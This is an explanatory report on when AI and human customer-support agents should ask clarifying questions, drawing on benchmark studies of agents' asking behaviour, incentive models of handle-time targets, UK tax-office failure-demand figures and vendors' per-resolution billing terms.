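Looking something up is usually the easiest alternative to asking a question, but it works only if the answer is in the record. Tang and colleagues designed their tasks around facts missing from records, such as an unwritten rule or a change that happened that morning. In the boots example, one in five customers with an address problem have not yet edited their accounts, so their records don't show the problem.

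An agent can also act on its best guess, say what it has assumed, and make it easy for the customer to object. For the boots, it might write, "I've cancelled the order. If the problem was just the address, reply within an hour and I'll restore it with the right one." Suppose restoring the order costs 2. If every customer with an address problem replies in time, the average loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, slightly less than the cost of asking. If only half of them do, the average loss rises to 4.4, and the agent should have asked.

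In their experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. Their value-of-information assistant adapted by asking fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method they compared. But the simulated user had a definite goal and could recognize a wrong answer. A customer who asks for a cancellation and gets one may not notice a mistake, so acting without asking is riskiest when her request is clear but mistaken.

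The agent could also guess the other way, by correcting the address and telling the customer that she can still cancel. With an edited address, this guess would be right nine times out of ten. But many people would resent a shop that did not carry out a plain request to cancel, even if it meant well, so the loss from a wrong guess may be well above 20.

Reversible steps are often safer. The shop might put the order on hold so that the parcel doesn't leave while the agent waits for a reply. This is particularly useful by email, where a question that would take half a minute in chat can take a day. Breese and Heckerman describe a similar technique for finding faults, in which someone changes a setting, sees what happens, and changes it back. If a computer can't print over a network, for example, trying to print locally helps show whether the computer or the network is at fault. A support agent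 could have a customer briefly switch her phone from wifi to mobile data to see whether the app loads. The test takes about as much time and effort as a question and doesn't depend on her memory.

### Whose loss and whose cost?

L is the hardest number in the formula to set. If the shop counts only its own costs, a wrong cancellation may mean little more than a refund fee, especially if the customer orders again. If the shop then sets L at 5, cancelling an order with an unedited address appears to lose only about 0.6 on average, so by the formula the agent shouldn't ask. The customer still has the same problem, but the calculation now leaves out most of the harm it does.

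A company could also make the opposite mistake of counting every lost sale as a loss, including sales to people who really want to cancel. Under the same formula, questions meant to change their minds would then seem worth asking. So L should measure the harm of misunderstanding the customer and exclude the company's interest in keeping her money.

Researchers choose how to value questions and outcomes. Yu and colleagues chose rewards that imply a question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding the right page by just 1.7 percentage points. When they raised the penalty for each question, the system asked a different number of questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measure outcomes by the share of missing details that the assistant recovers, and acknowledge that this can't show how much each detail matters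 to the user.

A question takes up the agent's time, which the company pays for, and the customer's effort and patience. With human agents, a company that considers only its wage bill will tend to ask too few questions. With an AI agent, another message costs the company almost nothing, so the same company may ask too many. Dong and colleagues define c as the effort a question demands of the user, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set its value. In the latter's factual-question task, messages carry no penalty up to a chosen length, after which the penalty rises steadily.

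Counting questions is a poor way to estimate that effort. M R and colleagues had 76 people use an AI assistant to recreate pictures, answering as many questions as they liked before the assistant produced an image. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with a version trained to ask more useful questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained version, and the trained version's images were closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, but each round took an average of 440 seconds, down from 534. The researchers did not measure how tiring people found the process, and someone paid to recreate a picture may be more patient than someone with a billing problem.

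Finally, the company needs an estimate of p, which it can't get from tickets coded only as "cancellation". The shop could look for customers who cancelled and then ordered the same item again within a day, especially to a different address. This search would miss those who bought their boots elsewhere, so the true figure is probably higher. But even an underestimate may be enough for a decision with a threshold of 0.05.

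## Do AI support agents ask when they should?

In most tests, AI agents ask too few questions. They tend to guess at missing information, and many of the questions they do ask are about something the user has already told them. Much of the evidence comes from office work, shopping and programming, because few tests of support agents measure how many questions the agents ask.

### Tests with support cases

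*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as assistants in six fields, including customer service. Another language model played the user, with particular needs that the assistant could learn about only from the conversation. Google's Gemini 3.8 did best on the customer-service tasks, scoring 94 out of 100. But across the six fields, models that did well on the tasks didn't necessarily meet users' individual needs. The test counts a need only after the user has expressed it, so it can't show how well an assistant would uncover an unstated one by asking.

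*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes two mistakes that agents make in diagnosis. In one, the agent accepts a customer's imprecise account of a device's state instead of running a diagnostic tool. In the other, the agent wrongly believes that it has no tool for a job, so it asks the customer or gives up. Using a tool would have been better in both cases, so the number of questions an agent asks can't show by itself whether it is diagnosing well.

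A customer's mistaken report does less harm when the agent can run its own tests. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave network troubleshooting agents tickets that sometimes blamed the wrong device or the wrong cause. The agents dropped the tickets' claims after their own probes contradicted the reported symptoms. However, the test is less demanding than it looks, because as long as the network has some fault, an agent that follows the ticket blindly can reach the same diagnosis as one that checks it.

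Better diagnosis can also make a conversation shorter. *DQA* (2026), by researchers at Amazon, describes an IT support agent that tracks the possible causes of a problem and updates them as the user replies. On 150 scenarios based on real support cases, it succeeded 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent for an agent that retrieved similar past cases at each turn. It also needed an average of 3.9 turns instead of 8.4. The two agents also searched past cases differently, so better questions may explain only part of the gain.

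Reports from companies that use these agents are mostly anecdotes. In December 2024, a business posted *Improving Fin AI responses to vague queries* on the forum of Intercom, a support-software company. The post said that Fin, Intercom's AI agent, answered vague messages with correct information that often wasn't what the customer needed. The business wanted Fin to ask clarifying questions first. Someone had advised it to set up follow-up questions for specific vague messages, which required predicting those messages.

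### How often do people ask?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, March 2025) reported that language models were one-third as likely as humans to start a clarification. In chat logs labeled by a language model, about 2 percent of the AI assistants' messages sought or offered clarification, compared with 6 percent of the users' messages.

This comparison is of users with assistants in the same chats, and a user who has just read a confusing answer may have more to clarify. Shaikh and colleagues also looked at conversations in which a person played the assistant, and that person clarified in 2 percent of messages too. The study is therefore weak evidence that a human in the assistant's place would ask more.

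*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), an older paper, makes a fairer comparison because it gave models the same conversations that people had faced and compared the next messages. The models' messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a "grounding act", a move that helps two speakers confirm that they understand each other. Clarifying questions are only one kind of grounding act, so the gap for questions alone could be larger or smaller. The models are also three years old now, and the human standard is not very high, given the librarians and doctors who skipped their questions.

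### Newer measurements

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models (two from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent with the fourth, NullClaw. Asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company may be able to change how often its agent asks by changing only the software around its model.

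Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with complete instructions but only 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. This was partly because the researchers never answered the agents' questions, and some runs ended when an agent asked one. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate without a goal to 36.6 percent.

When the instructions left out constraints, agents still finished the task in 77.5 percent of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every one of those runs broke an omitted rule. Agents rarely asked about such rules, so answering the questions they did ask would have raised success from zero to only about 3 percent. Most of these rules concerned permitted actions and access to data, but the customer who wants a cheaper phone plan before flying to Turkey presents a similar problem. The agent can change the plan without meeting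 any obstacle that would prompt it to ask about travel.

An agent could raise its asking rate by asking about everything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, use a score that penalises this. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or confused three to five essential facts in each. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who gave a useful answer only if the question concerned one of those facts. The score combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of the gaps it asked about:

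> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four gaps out of five has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5 percent. The results for the database tasks, where each model had three attempts, were:

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
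| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two OpenAI models asked about few of the gaps, although more than half of their questions were relevant. Gemini found far more gaps but also asked many irrelevant questions. No model solved more than 9.4 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask questions.

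Trinh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks without access to the database. Its recall fell from 61 to 11 percent, because many gaps become visible only after the model starts work. The same should apply in support. An agent that receives "I'd like to return the shoes" can't tell that the request is ambiguous until it opens the account and finds two pairs.

Agents can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never received the information succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 percent of the time. Receiving it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 percent, almost as high as with complete instructions. By 70 percent of the way through, receiving it no longer helped. Information about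 missing inputs, such as which data to use, could come later and still help, but agents that received it 90 percent of the way through did worse than agents that never received it.

The researchers then let three models decide for themselves whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two asked, on average, about halfway through the work. A support conversation is usually much shorter, but it may contain a step that the agent can't undo, such as a cancellation, and the agent has to ask about the customer's goal before taking that step.

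Some agents get the right result without asking because they guess correctly, and a test that scores only the final result would give these guesses full marks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) had agents choose items on websites for users whose requests were ambiguous. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs by four models. In 69 of them, the agent picked the item while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different choices. The agent received a clarifying answer before choosing in only three runs. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting information. On the easier tasks, 22.7 percent of the successes relied on something the agent had not properly established.

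The newest models may be better at this. On the easier tasks in Wan and colleagues' mildest missing-information condition, OpenAI's Astra asked for an average of 1.0 facts per attempt, while the other eight models asked for between 0.2 and 0.6. When nothing was missing, Astra still asked for 0.2 facts, while the others almost never asked for any. On the harder tasks, nearly all the models asked for nothing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, found that GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model asked in more than 5 percent.

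### Telling an agent to ask more

AI agents sometimes notice that a request is unclear or incomplete but respond without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) had models judge whether questions were ambiguous, then gave them the same questions to answer. The models often recognised the ambiguity but rarely asked about it. Adding retrieved text made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This matters for support because many AI agents retrieve the company's help articles to answer customers. An article on returns gives the model material for an answer, but it doesn't identify which pair of shoes the customer means. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in agents that write research reports. The agents often overlooked gaps in a request, and when they did notice one, they often proceeded without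 asking.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) found that prompting data-science agents changed how often they asked questions without making them much better at recognising when a question mattered. When the prompt encouraged questions, the agents asked on ambiguous tasks, but also on tasks whose instructions were already complete. A prompt that discouraged questions cut the needless ones along with many of the useful ones.

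Asking more questions raised accuracy in one test and lowered it in another. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries stopped asking too soon. Their accuracy was 64.9 percent when they had to ask two questions and 88.9 percent when they had to ask ten. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which tested ambiguous factual questions, a strategy of asking many clarifying questions more than doubled the length of conversations and lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 59.8 percent. The strategy reduced wrong assumptions, but the assistants repeated themselves and asked irrelevant questions. Perhaps the database requests left out enough information to make ten questions useful, while an ambiguous factual question usually needs only one.

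Better ways of deciding when to ask seem more promising than a general instruction. On simulated household tasks, Matsnev's method of reporting two kinds of doubt separately raised the F1 score for asking by 73 percent compared with using a single confidence figure. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model by training it on a version of their score.

### Four failures in a transcript

Suppose the customer with two pairs of shoes on her account, trainers and sandals, wants to return the sandals. The agent could fail her in four ways:

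| Failure | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Never asking | The agent writes, "I've sent you a return label for the trainers." |
| Asking what the record shows | The agent writes, "What have you ordered from us?" She is signed in, and it has already opened both orders. |
| Asking several things at once | The agent writes, "Which pair is it, what's wrong with it, have you worn it, and do you want a refund or an exchange?" She replies, "The sandals, too small." |
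| Ignoring the answer | The agent asks which pair she means. She says the sandals, and it sends a label for the trainers. |

A reviewer who reads only the messages will often miss the first failure. If the agent had happened to pick the sandals, the conversation would have looked efficient. The reviewer needs to see the account to know that the agent was guessing.

Agents often ask for known information. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated, 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives an example from airline support. A customer booking a flight for a friend doesn't remember his date of birth but says that it's in his profile. The agent replies that it can't open the profile without the friend's user ID.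 The customer moves on to how she wants to pay, and the agent asks again for the date of birth or the ID. The paper lists this as a missed look-up. Agents sometimes ask for known information deliberately, such as a postcode to confirm a customer's identity.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, separates details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. Even the best agent asked about only 44.3 percent of the details only the user knew. Adding a clarification step raised this share and the success rate, but also led agents to ask more unnecessary questions about details they could have looked up.

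How many questions an agent should ask at once depends partly on the channel. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) marks voice agents down for giving callers too many details or questions at a time, because callers can't reread them. But Wan and colleagues consider it efficient to request every missing fact in a single message. That makes sense by email, where replies are slow. Even there, the agent should leave out questions that an earlier answer could make pointless. For example, it needn't ask whether a customer wants to exchange her sandals for a larger pair if the shop has none.

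Tests that focus on questions can easily miss an agent that ignores the answer. Ask-F1 gives credit for a relevant question whatever the agent does next, so the failure shows only in the share of tasks solved. Huang and colleagues couldn't observe it because their agents never received a reply. A repeated question is one visible sign that an agent ignored the answer. In conversations about factual questions, assistants using the heavy clarifying strategy in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* repeated themselves an average of 1.8 times, up from 0.1 without it, although some users may have given unhelpful answers the first time.

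### What users do after a wrong guess

When an assistant guesses wrong, the user has to correct it. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, users corrected language models or rephrased their requests much more often than people did with a human assistant. In one dataset, about 11 percent of sessions began when a user returned within 30 minutes to correct or reword an earlier request.

Problems also tended to continue once they began. Overall, 12 percent of messages were corrections or repeated attempts at the same request, but this rose to 30 percent when the previous message had also been one. Difficult requests probably account for some of this, so a clarifying question at the start wouldn't have prevented all of it. These were also general chats, in which the user could usually see that an answer was wrong, unlike the customer who asked to cancel her boots.

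## Why do time and turn counts penalise diagnostic work?

When an agent guesses wrong and the customer comes back, the company records two contacts. If both were short, its average handle time looks better than if one longer contact had solved the problem.

Suppose a broadband company has two agents. Agent A takes 6 minutes per call and solves 60 percent of problems. Agent B asks more questions, takes 8 minutes and solves 90 percent. If every customer with an unsolved problem calls again, and each new call has the same chance of success, A's customers need an average of 1.67 calls and B's need 1.11. A's customers therefore take up an average of 10 minutes of agent time and B's take up 8.9, even though B's average handle time is a third longer.

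Some customers give up instead. Let r be the share of customers with unsolved problems who call again. Each of A's calls then leads to 0.4r further calls on average, and each of B's to 0.1r, which gives:

> minutes per customer with A = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.4r)
>
> minutes per customer with B = 8 ÷ (1 − 0.1r)

The two are equal when r is about 0.77. Below that, A is cheaper for the company.

| Share who call again | Minutes per customer, A | Minutes per customer, B | Eventually solved, A | Eventually solved, B |
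|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 77% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.4 | 75% | 95% |
| 0% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 60% | 90% |

Speed targets therefore save the company time when customers give up. If half of those whose problem isn't solved give up, A saves 55 seconds per customer but leaves an extra one in five customers with the problem they called about. The time per solved problem stays at 10 minutes for A and 8.9 for B for any value of r, because customers who give up reduce the total minutes and the number of solved problems in the same proportion.

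In a real call centre, customers whose problems A didn't solve often reach another agent when they call back. If they all reach B, A's original callers take an average of 9.6 minutes each, but A's record includes only 6 of those minutes. The rest go on B's record, and may raise her average if the returning problems are harder than usual. Next-issue avoidance also counts against the agent, because the warning adds a minute to her call and nobody records the later call it prevented.

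### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job and can't measure another. A simple version of their model fits support work. An agent divides her attention between finishing calls quickly (s) and diagnosis (d). The company pays her a fixed wage β plus a bonus of α for each unit of s. Her effort has a personal cost C, which depends only on the total, so her overall gain is:

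> β + αs − C(s + d)

If she moves one unit of attention from diagnosis to speed, her pay rises by α and the work is no harder for her. So with any bonus above zero, she does best by doing no diagnosis. Without a bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her attention as the company asks. If the work is worthless without some diagnosis, the company does best to pay a fixed wage, even if speed is valuable and easy to measure. She still works for a fixed wage because the model assumes people are happy to put in some effort without a bonus.

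Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to builders who remodel homes. A homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Contracts for such work seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive.

The result is so extreme because the agent can swap one kind of effort for the other freely and gains nothing from helping customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out a more general case, in which the best bonus for speed, before a reduction for risk and measurement error, is:

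> Bₛ − B_d × C_sd ÷ C_dd

Here Bₛ and B_d are the value to the company of a little more effort on speed and on diagnosis. C_sd is how much harder diagnosis gets when the agent puts more effort into speed, and C_dd is how quickly diagnosis gets harder as the agent does more of it. The bonus for speed should be smaller when diagnosis is more valuable or when speed interferes with it more. But C_sd can be negative if, say, agents get faster by learning their way around the customer records. They may then find diagnosis easier too, in which case a bonus for speed helps with both.

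The paper also concludes that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, with stronger bonuses in the first. A support company could follow this by sending simple requests to a team with time targets and difficult ones to a team without them. But a customer who writes "Please cancel my order" because of a wrong address appears to have a simple request, so she would go to the team with time targets, which has less reason to ask why she wants to cancel.

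### Sending calls to the agents who solve them

Some models of call centres include customers who have to call again. de Véricourt and Zhou (2005), in *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure*, began with a European telecommunications company whose customers had to speak to more than three agents, on average, to get a simple problem solved. The researchers attributed the failures to high staff turnover, which left agents undertrained, and to the common practice of paying agents by number of calls or handle time.

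Their model gives each group of agents a speed and a chance of solving the problem, and assumes that every customer with an unsolved problem calls back at once. To minimise customers' total time, including repeat calls, the company should rank agents by their chance of solving a problem divided by their average minutes per call. A scores 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1 and B scores 0.9 ÷ 8 = 0.1125, so B should get the next call if she is free. If she is busy, having the customer wait for her can be better than sending the call to A.

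De Véricourt and Zhou also tested two groups of agents that worked at the same speed but differed in how often they solved problems. A manager who measured only speed would see no difference between the groups and assign calls at random. In most of the tests, random assignment made customers' total time much longer than sending calls first to the group that solved problems more often. The researchers suggest that companies should judge and pay agents by the same ranking rather than by speed alone.

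The ranking still worked well when customers called back after an average of more than five hours. But it can be worth sending a returning customer to the agent who took the first call, even if another group scores higher. When the other group scored 50 percent higher, this was worthwhile if each repeat attempt with the same agent was at least 4 percent faster than the last. An agent who has already ruled out two causes of a fault could easily save that much time.

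These results depend on customers returning. *Threshold Routing to Trade Off Waiting and Call Resolution in Call Centers* treats waiting and resolution as separate goals, and measures resolution by the share of calls that don't lead to a callback. *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers* (Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues, 2012) also separates the two goals, and considers agents who differ from one another. A company can then decide how much extra waiting it will accept for better answers. But a measure based on callbacks counts a customer who gives up as a success, so it would overrate A whenever r is below 1.

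### What agents do under a time limit

Harolikar's *Is Average Handle Time an Important Contact Center Metric?* describes a large American company that set an 8-minute target for handle time on a consulting firm's recommendation. Customers' problems often took longer, and agents who exceeded the target got poor reviews. The company had no rule about outgoing calls, so agents began ending calls before the limit and calling the customer straight back, and one told her customer she was doing this.

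The customer still got help, but the company's figures became less useful. If an agent splits a 14-minute call into an 8-minute incoming call and a 6-minute outgoing one, the average for incoming calls is 8 minutes, or 7 if the outgoing call is counted too. An agent can also get under the limit without working any faster by transferring the call to a colleague, who may have to ask the same questions again.

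Rushing a call is harder to spot than hanging up on a customer. de Véricourt and Zhou note that agents under pressure sometimes end a call without checking that they have fixed the underlying problem. The customer may leave satisfied, as the boots customer probably did, and the call still goes on record as short and successful.

Forrester's *Cancel The “Cost Center” Culture In Customer Service* reports that the American health insurer Cigna pushed its agents' handle times down and ended up with poor outcomes for customers, costly repeat calls and high staff turnover. The Marketing Society's *What gets measured gets done* describes a company whose calls got longer. Each agent took fewer calls per day, but the total number of calls fell by even more because agents solved more problems the first time. The company could then leave vacancies unfilled, and its costs fell while satisfaction rose.

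The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a company full of A's became a company full of B's, and every customer with an unsolved problem called again, calls would be 33 percent longer but there would be 33 percent fewer of them. Total call time would fall by 11 percent (1.33 × 0.67 = 0.89). But these are short accounts by business advisers and a marketing association, without figures or comparison groups. Companies that drop a time target may also improve training or software at the same time, and companies where dropping it went badly have less reason to talk about it.

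Other companies have dropped the targets without reporting what happened next. Klie (2016), in *Are Contact Center Metrics Becoming Passé?*, cites the shoe retailer Zappos, which publicised a call of 10 hours and 43 minutes as proof of its dedication to customers. EMS, a call-centre contractor in Nebraska, told its roughly 250 to 300 agents to take a little longer if it would save the customer from calling again. Harolikar describes a technical support team whose company used handle times only to plan shifts. The agents could research a problem after the call and ring the customer back, and they usually took no other calls until they had solved it or handed it over. He thought they seemed happier, but he doesn't report how many more problems they solved.

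Evidence on satisfaction supports the same conclusion, though it is mostly correlational. Among Brazilian call centres serving one telecommunications company, only two standard indicators, first-contact resolution and the time agents spent on a call after it ended, had a statistically significant relationship to satisfaction. SQM Group, which sells call-centre research, says that each 1 percent improvement in first-contact resolution brings a 1 percent improvement in satisfaction. Easy problems probably account for some of this, because agents are more likely to solve them at once and customers are more likely to be pleased. Better diagnosis of difficult problems might bring a larger or smaller gain.

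### Failure demand

The British management consultant John Seddon uses the term "failure demand" for contacts caused by an earlier failure, such as the repeat calls from A's customers. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), estimated that 72 percent of the calls it received in 2023-24 were failure demand, up from 65 percent in 2018-19. In Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025), a Treasury minister gives 70 percent for 2022-23, 72 percent for 2023-24 and 76 percent for 2024-25. He also says no figures exist for earlier years, which seems to conflict with the 2018-19 figure, so the longer trend is uncertain.

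The three-quarters of calls in HMRC's count include those that arose because HMRC left something undone or did it badly, but also those caused by customers' and employers' mistakes, calls from people who wanted reassurance, and some questions that online guidance could have answered. At least 13 percent of all calls were from people asking about progress. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had no figures for the other categories, so nobody can tell how many calls came from people whose problem an adviser had misunderstood.

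The percentage can also rise while the number of failure demand calls falls. HMRC received 38.3 million calls in total in 2022-23. It received 33.5 million in 2024-25, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. If the minister's percentages apply to all calls, failure demand fell from about 26.8 million calls to about 25.5 million. HMRC had expected the percentage to rise as more people did simple tasks online instead of by phone.

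HMRC's handle times are just as hard to interpret. The average rose from 11 minutes 24 seconds in 2019-20 to 15 minutes 4 seconds in the first 11 months of 2023-24. The National Audit Office suggests several possible reasons: simple questions had moved online, tax affairs had become more complicated, advisers may have become less efficient, and callers who finally got through may have raised more problems at once. HMRC found it difficult to work out how much each reason mattered, and a time target would penalise longer calls whatever the cause.

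In surveys during those 11 months, customers said that 71 percent of handled calls had resolved their query. If all the remaining customers kept calling back with the same chance of success, each query would take an average of about 21 minutes of advisers' time. Raising the resolution rate to 80 percent would save as much time as cutting 1 minute 42 seconds from every call. The saving would be smaller if some of those customers gave up or found the answer online.

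### The case for speed

A long call can delay everyone behind it, and good diagnosis doesn't help callers who never reach an adviser. In 2022-23, HMRC's callers spent 7 million hours, or 798 years, waiting for an adviser, while advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls. The average wait has since fallen, from 18 minutes 38 seconds in 2024-25 to 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2025-26, and HMRC says it is now below nine minutes. LondonLovesBusiness' *The taxman's callous divide as VIPs get answers* reports that callers still spent 435 years on hold in 2025-26 and hung up about 2.4 million times before an adviser answered.

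Repeat calls can change which agent's customers wait longer. Suppose A and B each work alone and get five new customers an hour, at random times, with call lengths that vary widely around the agent's average. If nobody calls again, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 6 minutes for A's customers and 16 for B's. B's calls are only 2 minutes longer, but they leave her less spare time to catch up after a busy spell. If every unsolved customer goes straight back into the queue, A's customers wait about 50 minutes in total over all their calls, and B's wait about 25.

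Companies also need handle times to decide how many people to employ. Managers of large call centres argue that a one-second change in the average call can change costs by millions of dollars a year. The call centres in SQM Group's research had an average annual budget of $21 million and spent 63 percent of it on labour. If calls became 10 percent longer and their number stayed the same, such a centre would need roughly 10 percent more staff, at a cost of about $1.3 million. Harolikar thinks companies should use handle time mainly for planning, but also to find slow software and agents who need training. EMS still compared the time its agents spent talking with the time they spent waiting for calls, because its clients were paying for both.

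Some of the time that a limit removes is padding. Harolikar counted seven scripted thank-yous in one call, which added about 12 or 13 seconds. An agent also wastes the customer's time by asking why they want to return a coat that the shop will accept back for any reason. Extra minutes do not always help the customer. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Harvard Business Review, 2010) found that exceeding customers' expectations, for example with a refund or a free product, made them only slightly more loyal than meeting their needs did.

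Handle time includes both padding and diagnosis without distinguishing between them, and an agent under pressure to shorten calls may cut the diagnosis first. Her employer may require padding such as thank-yous, and a supervisor listening to the call would notice if she left them out but is less likely to notice a missing question about the customer's address.

### Turn counts for AI agents

Much of the case for speed disappears when an AI agent does the work. It can usually talk to many customers at once, so one long conversation doesn't keep the next customer waiting, and the company doesn't need to hire anyone to cover it. Each extra message still uses some computing power and some of the customer's time, which companies can track by counting turns.

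Suppose AI agent A takes 6 turns and solves 60 percent of problems, while AI agent B takes 8 turns and solves 90 percent. Each turn costs the company 1 cent. Customers with unsolved problems either give up or reach a human agent, which costs $5. B costs 2 cents more in turns than A but leaves 30 percentage points fewer customers with an unsolved problem. B is therefore cheaper overall if more than about 1.3 percent of customers with unsolved problems reach a human, because 0.3 × 0.013 × $5 is about 2 cents. The prices are invented, but the threshold will always be far below the 77 percent for the two human agents when turns are cheap and handovers are expensive.

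If a company makes it nearly impossible to reach a person, A can still be cheaper. A may even look more successful, depending on how the company counts customers who give up when it calculates its resolution rate.

A turn count penalises clarifying questions but not record lookups. The agent that cancels the boots order immediately needs two turns, the request and the reply. Asking what went wrong adds two more, which doubles the count even if the customer answers in ten seconds. Looking up the order adds none. A turn target therefore gives developers a good reason to have the agent check the record before it asks, but it also favours an agent that skips the question when the record doesn't contain the answer.

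Putting four questions in one message also reduces turns, but it gives the customer more to read and type. Fewer, longer exchanges can still save time overall, as they did with M R and colleagues' picture-making assistant.

The multitask model also applies when developers use turn counts to train an AI agent or to choose between versions of one. A penalty for each turn works like the bonus for speed. If the developers also reward an outcome that a clarifying question can improve, such as getting the boots to the right address, the agent can learn to ask the question even though it adds two turns. If they reward only carrying out the literal request, the question adds two turns of penalty and no reward, so training will tend to remove it.

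Good diagnosis can lower turn counts, as it did for Amazon's *DQA* agent, but an agent that guesses can be just as brief. To tell the two apart, a company has to compare conversations about similar problems and check whether each customer's problem went away.

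## What does a resolution rate count when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent's resolution rate is usually based on the conversation alone, although a company has to look beyond the conversation to find out whether the problem went away. Companies also disagree about what should count as a resolution. Zendesk, which sells support software, writes that definitions across the market vary "wildly".

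Two customers from earlier examples show the differences. An AI agent tells the television customer with the expired bank card to reinstall the app, which doesn't help, and she gives up without writing back. The customer with the boots replies "Ok thanks" when the agent cancels her order.

| Count | What it requires | Television customer | Boots customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | The customer never reached a person | Yes | Yes |
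| Containment | The conversation ended with the AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| Assumed resolution | The agent answered and the customer stopped writing | Yes | No, because she confirmed |
| Confirmed resolution | The customer said that the answer helped | No | Yes |
| Resolution judged by a model | A language model read the conversation and considered the problem solved | Depends on the model | Probably |

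If an AI agent transfers a caller to a queue and she hangs up before anyone answers, the call was deflected, because she never reached a person, but it wasn't contained, because it didn't end with the AI agent. Some vendors use "resolution" to mean either deflection or containment. Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* uses it to mean containment, counting any conversation that the AI agent handles without passing it to a person.

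Even the stricter counts miss the boots customer's problem. She confirmed the cancellation, and a model that reads only the conversation would find no sign of a wrong address.

### What the vendors charge for

Several vendors now charge per resolution, so the definition of a resolution affects the client's bill as well as the advertised rate. Intercom has renamed itself Fin, after its AI agent, and Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it had agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce also sells its own AI agent, Help Agent.

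| Vendor | Price per resolution | Silence before it counts | Customer gives up silently after an answer | Customer ignores a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours with another company's help desk | Charge | No charge |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | Charge | Possible charge |
| Zendesk | Not public | 72 hours | Charge only if a model considers the problem solved | Probably no charge |

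Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Fin charges the same for confirmed and assumed resolutions. If a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and transfers her to a person. If she later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge. As written, that rule doesn't cover a customer who phones instead.

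There is also an exception when a company has Fin collect information from customers who ask for a person. If such a customer stops replying without providing it, Fin marks the conversation as resolved and Intercom charges for it. Outsiders can mistake the terms for stricter ones. For example, Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge only when the customer confirms that the answer worked.

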